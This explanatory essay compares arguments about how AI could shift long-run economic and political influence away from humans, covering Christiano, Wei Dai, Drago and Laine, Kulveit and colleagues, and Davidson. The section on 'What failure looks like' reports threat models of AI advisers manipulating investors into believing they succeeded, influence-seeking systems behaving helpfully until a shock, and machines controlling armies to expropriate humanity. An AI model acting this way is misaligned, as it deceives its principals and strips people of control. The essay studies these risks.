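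A minority can also make threats. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% have no matching threat, because carrying it out would destroy what they want to keep. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover such cases, since it assumes the total is fixed. Christiano is unsure how serious this is, though he could imagine it being "a big deal". He is less concerned that AIs with explicit goals might merge into one efficient coalition while humans quarrel. Humans could, for example, hold lotteries that concentrate influence in a few winners, or divide up what they produce together and decide later how to use it.

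Finally, humans care about things other than the distant future. Suppose the AI owns 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to the distant future, while humans devote a tenth of their 99%. Humans then contribute 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI 1%, so the AI's share of long-run influence is 1/10.9, or about 9%. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even recover by taxing savers.

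Whether the AI's share rises only once depends on how people save. If humans set aside a tenth of their wealth in funds that reinvest everything, the funds grow as fast as the AI's holdings and the AI's share stays at 9%. If they instead keep all their wealth in a single fund and reinvest a tenth of each year's return, the AI's share keeps growing. At a 5% return, it goes from 1% to half of the world's resources in about 105 years. Ordinary families' saving is closer to the second case, since each generation is free to spend what the last one left.

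Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He adds that a large majority needn't rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from acting harmfully. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Claude's constitution, is more pessimistic. In a later talk, he argued that even if people solve alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A person who refuses to win by cruel means can't copy a cruel strategy without giving up those values.

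### Wei Dai's criticism

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, called Christiano's treatment of human short-sightedness "too glib". Dai argued that if people would, on reflection, want to give the long term much more weight, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano said this worried him too, especially the possibility that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

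Christiano wanted AI that serves its users' short-term preferences and stays corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai's deeper objection was that such an AI may respect its users' mistakes while an unaligned rival plans far ahead with superhuman skill. In his example, a person playing chess against a superhuman AI can see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another AI that plays purely to win.

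Christiano answered that the aligned AI would use the same methods as its rival to find good plans, but apply them to gaining flexible influence, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. By short-term preferences he meant what the user would want after reflection, including something as broad as making money for the user while keeping the user in control of it. If the user and the AI both understood that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI should gather them too.

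Dai replied that a user can know a rival is gathering better resources and still have no corrigible way to match it. Christiano said he probably wouldn't have time to continue, and they left the disagreement unresolved. He had explained what the AI should aim for, but not how a user could check a plan too complex to understand. The dilemma doesn't arise in the 2014 model because the manager has exactly the owner's values, so the owner never needs to intervene. But nobody can yet specify their values that well, which is why owners would want flexible influence.

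### Influence may shift before it settles

Christiano's 2014 essay concludes that influence may crystallize, and that much of it may first shift to machines with alien values. Together, these would be bad for humans. Shares of influence would be least stable while people are still learning to align machines and new kinds of capital are appearing, and the distribution at the end of that period could then last. If machines with values that nobody intended held 40% of the world's resources when shares stopped changing, then under the naive model they would have 40% of the influence over the future.

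One reader of Millidge's essay accepted his forecast but did not regard it as a loss, arguing that people could come to see sophisticated AIs as deserving a share of the future, much as human children do. A decade earlier, Christiano had warned against relying on this attitude, though he found it tempting to be cosmopolitan about machines that own much of the future and assert their own liberty. The attitude is a product of human preferences, and he saw no more reason to expect machines to share it automatically than to expect it of bacteria, self-driving cars or corporations.

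The comparison with bacteria looks too strong for today's AI systems. Anthropic expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because human text plays a large role in its training. But an AI can understand tolerance without being tolerant, and under the naive model, a machine that lacks tolerance would not need to acquire it to keep its share.

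## Redistribution and political power: the later arguments compared

Even an owner with perfectly loyal machines can lose a fortune to taxes. Christiano's answer in 2014 was that once most individuals are machines, there is a good chance that at least some states would give them significant political representation, since denying them any would take a "surprisingly oppressive regime". Redistribution would then have no particular reason to work against the values those machines share with their owners.

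### If machines vote, and if they don't

This works only if machines vote and each owner's share of the machine voters matches their share of wealth. Elections would then resemble shareholder meetings. If votes were divided in proportion to American households' holdings of public stock, the richest 1% would have a majority.

The two conditions are in tension. A machine with exactly its owner's values would vote as its owner does, and the owner could make a million copies of it before an election. Human voters therefore have a good reason to deny it the vote, however sympathetic it seems. They would have more reason to give the vote to machines with interests of their own, but those machines might vote to tax the owner.

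Voting wouldn't protect a small owner either, since 99% of voters can always take from the other 1%. Christiano claims only that nothing would single out one owner's values. Even that seems doubtful for patient values, because owners who save everything while others spend would be a conspicuous target.

If only humans vote, redistribution reduces an owner's share just as wages do. Suppose everyone reinvests all their income, and the government takes a fifth of all capital income and pays it out equally. A large owner gets almost nothing back, so their share halves every time the economy doubles five times. That takes about 70 years at 5% growth, and seven or eight years if the economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's example. A tax at a fairly ordinary rate could therefore stop influence from crystallizing, and would work sooner if growth were faster. Two arguments from 2025 cast doubt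 on whether human voters could still rely on such a tax once states no longer need their work.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025, Drago and Laine argue that AI will make wealth more powerful while removing the incentive to share it. The series includes a revised version of an earlier essay in which Laine disputed the common view that money won't matter after AGI.

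In their account, AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labor. At present, the best work is hard to buy because investors often can't judge talent in fields they don't know, very talented people are rare, and many of them care more about a mission than about pay. But if an AI is an excellent researcher, anyone who can afford the chips can run a copy of it. Money then buys results more easily than ever, while people who start without money lose the main way outsiders have displaced insiders. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which a family owes its standing to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

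This resembles Christiano's crystallization, but they reach it through the end of social mobility and give patience no special role. Under the naive model, their new aristocracy would still have some turnover, because heirs who spent freely would become poorer relative to heirs who saved.

The "curse" concerns incentives. Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Schools and courts pay for themselves when they make citizens more productive. If a state gets its revenue from taxing AI companies instead, that return disappears.

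Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of rich countries' government revenue comes from AI and related companies. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if that share approached the share Norway gets from oil, about 30%, or Saudi Arabia, 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine also predicted that companies would stop hiring junior staff before they dismissed anyone, which is roughly the pattern in the American payroll data on young workers.

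They don't expect goodwill to fill the gap. Citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, they note that every large reduction in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Competition between states also discourages redistribution, because a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

### What oil states show

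The evidence comes mostly from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many of them have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94%. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, or 59%. Infant mortality normally covers only the first year of life, so the levels may not be strictly comparable, but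 the difference in progress is very large.

Oil states with similar rents have treated their people very differently, so something other than resource income must decide how a state treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this for oil states but doubt that fear of revolt will protect people from an automated state, since AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. The worry is reasonable, but evidence from oil states can't test it, because every oil state still needs people to staff its army and police.

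Norway is the main counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen, and the country ranks second on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But Norway had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage.

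This suggests that the order matters, which is somewhat encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI income arrives. But Norway is an incomplete test, because if 30% of its revenue comes from oil, about 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. No country has yet shown that a democracy survives when its government hardly needs its citizens.

Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They favor tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them. As a later step, they propose aligning AI systems closely to individual users, so that each person earns income from agents that rely on that person's judgment. They also want defenses against AI-enabled attacks, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralize control of AI. Their political proposals include campaign finance reform,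 faster courts, and public funds that own stakes in automated companies and pay citizens directly.

They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from sitting on company boards. The ban might stop machines from accumulating wealth for themselves, but it wouldn't affect Christiano's conclusion, since his machines can serve their owners without owning anything. Personal agents fit his model better. If nearly everyone owned machines that shared their values when influence settled, that broad distribution would last as reliably under his model as an oligarchy would.

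### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reach a bleaker conclusion, that even owners and rulers may lose control. A version appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word alignment to institutions as well as to machines. An institution is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People align institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Institutions also stay aligned implicitly, because they can't function without people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers and officials, and their soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is easy to overlook, since nobody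 has seen an economy or a state without it.

Culture works in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them or lose to those of healthier communities. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, an ideology no longer needs living followers, which removes one limit on how harmful it can become.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humanity's total share of influence falls. People may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, and this could continue for a long time before anyone felt poorer, as it did for the landowners Millidge describes. In absolute disempowerment, people can't obtain necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

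Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments no longer fund the government, so they have less leverage over it, and it can cut off their income. The same objection applies to the tax in the example above and to the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose. Such a tax could keep halving the largest owners' shares and still leave everyone else dependent on whoever runs the treasury.

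People who depend on the state can still have political power. Retirees in many countries live largely on public pensions, and politicians court them. But retirees vote alongside workers whom the state needs, and those workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to collect them later. It is much less clear whether an electorate made up entirely of dependents would keep its power.

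Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labor and capital, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They treat limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more value people give up by observing a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that comply may lose ground to countries that don't. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

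### *What failure looks like* and Bostrom's "whimper"

The paper on gradual disempowerment cites Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes what may happen if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. The paper does not cite his 2014 essay.

In the slower half of that account, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reported crime, than goals they can't, such as actual safety. Human reasoning about what people want gradually stops steering events. Christiano contrasts, for example, "wealth on paper" with effective control over resources. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

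This seriously qualifies the 2014 argument. In the naive model, a resource belongs to whatever values it serves, so these investors have lost their influence without losing any money, and a record of who owns what would not show the change.

The faster half concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain more. Such systems could behave helpfully until a war, cyberattack or other shock, when so many automated systems might fail together that people couldn't recover. Carl Shulman, who coauthored the work on AGI and lock-in, objected in a comment that Christiano's wording hides the role of force. He reads both halves as ending with machines that control the armies and could expropriate humanity. If so, people who own property would be no safer than people who have only a vote.

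Christiano called these two endings "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". The terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of existential risks, where a bang is a sudden disaster and a whimper is a slow loss of what humanity could have become. Christiano had already used this classification in a 2014 essay to describe influence drifting to machines with alien values and staying there. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 version, in which one kind of whimper is the erosion of human potential or core values through evolution. Their paper and the 2014 essay therefore both draw on Bostrom, though neither derives directly from the other.

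Drago and Laine never name Christiano in their series. In a list of alignment methods, they link to a paper he co-wrote on AI safety through debate, but they never link to his work on capital. They also link to *Gradual Disempowerment* and thank David Duvenaud, who co-wrote it, for reviewing drafts.

### The arguments side by side

| | Christiano (2014) | Drago and Laine | Kulveit and colleagues |
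|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Owners can own the workforce and set its values | States and companies no longer profit from investing in people | The economy, culture and states no longer need people |
| Who ends up with influence | The values of patient owners, perhaps with a large part going to alien machines | Existing owners, AI companies and states | Possibly no human |
| Must AI be misaligned? | No; owners keep control only if it is aligned | No | No, though critics dispute this |
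| What would prevent it | Redistribution under human control (inferred; the essay proposes no remedy) | Useful work for people, widely owned AI and strong democracies | Limits on AI and stronger human influence, but no complete plan |

The arguments differ most over taxes. Christiano thinks redistribution is strong enough to break up large fortunes, unless machines get the right to vote. Drago and Laine expect governments to lose their reason to spend the money on citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens even if governments do spend it on citizens. All three could be right, in which case a government might tax the owners of capital heavily without giving ordinary people any more power.

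### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital, which humans own. If they earn wages, competition between copies may push them down to running costs, and governments could tax more than half of the rest. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and he thinks a group that small could coordinate. He guesses that a world where alignment works but every human loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment.

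Kulveit replied that an owner's formal rights may not give the owner real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. A reader pointed out that kings lost this power through civil war, execution and the threat of more, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The reader seems right about the history, but the example still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

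Kulveit also argued that people who live on capital would depend more on the state, because the state enforces property rights. Davidson questioned this, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud, defending the paper, replied that losing property is worse for people without wages, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on capital may starve. He also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in several leading AI companies at the time. Davidson replied that such restrictions would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest and reduce the influence of everyone else, including AI systems.

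Much of the disagreement is about what counts as aligned. Duvenaud argued in Robert Wiblin's interview (2025) that people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what it's told. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they serve the institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If they obey the president personally, the country has moved toward dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice the problem and change the systems' goals. Neither side has settled this, and it matters for redistribution because a tax helps citizens only if the systems that collect and spend it are still accountable to them.

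Kulveit (2025) had already complained in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that critics answer worries about each institution by relying on another. They expect states to regulate the economy and culture to restrain states, although all of these would be losing their need for people at the same time. Davidson's proposal to tax AI wages does rely on the state in this way. But he also points out that the institutions start out fairly well aligned, so they might keep each other aligned instead of making each other worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions could make each other worse, but they don't show that this effect would be stronger than the positive one.

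Davidson also thinks people don't need to act yet, because a gradual process would leave time to understand it and to use powerful AI against it. Defenders of the paper doubt that leaders would use the time well. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. This seems most plausible where competition is fierce and leaders care little about what happens after them, unlike the patient owners Christiano described, who would refuse such a bargain.

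### Objections to the intelligence curse

One reader of Laine's earlier essay doubted that society would become static. The reader argued that if AI makes work cheap, value should shift to whatever is still scarce, and new divisions would form around those bottlenecks and split up the existing powers. Drago and Laine also expect land, energy and computing power to stay valuable. The objection weakens their prediction of a permanent aristocracy, much as Millidge's argument about new industries does. It does less to weaken their argument about incentives, since a state funded by taxes on energy companies needs its citizens no more than one funded by taxes on AI.

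Another objection is that the rich could become wealthy enough to support everyone by giving away a small share of their money. Laine calculated that American billionaires would need to become about 70,000 times richer for 1% of their wealth to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That is roughly 16 doublings, or 24 years if wealth doubles every 18 months. Mass poverty therefore looks avoidable, provided some of the rich still care about distant strangers by then. But the donors would keep the other 99%, and the recipients would have no way to make them give again.
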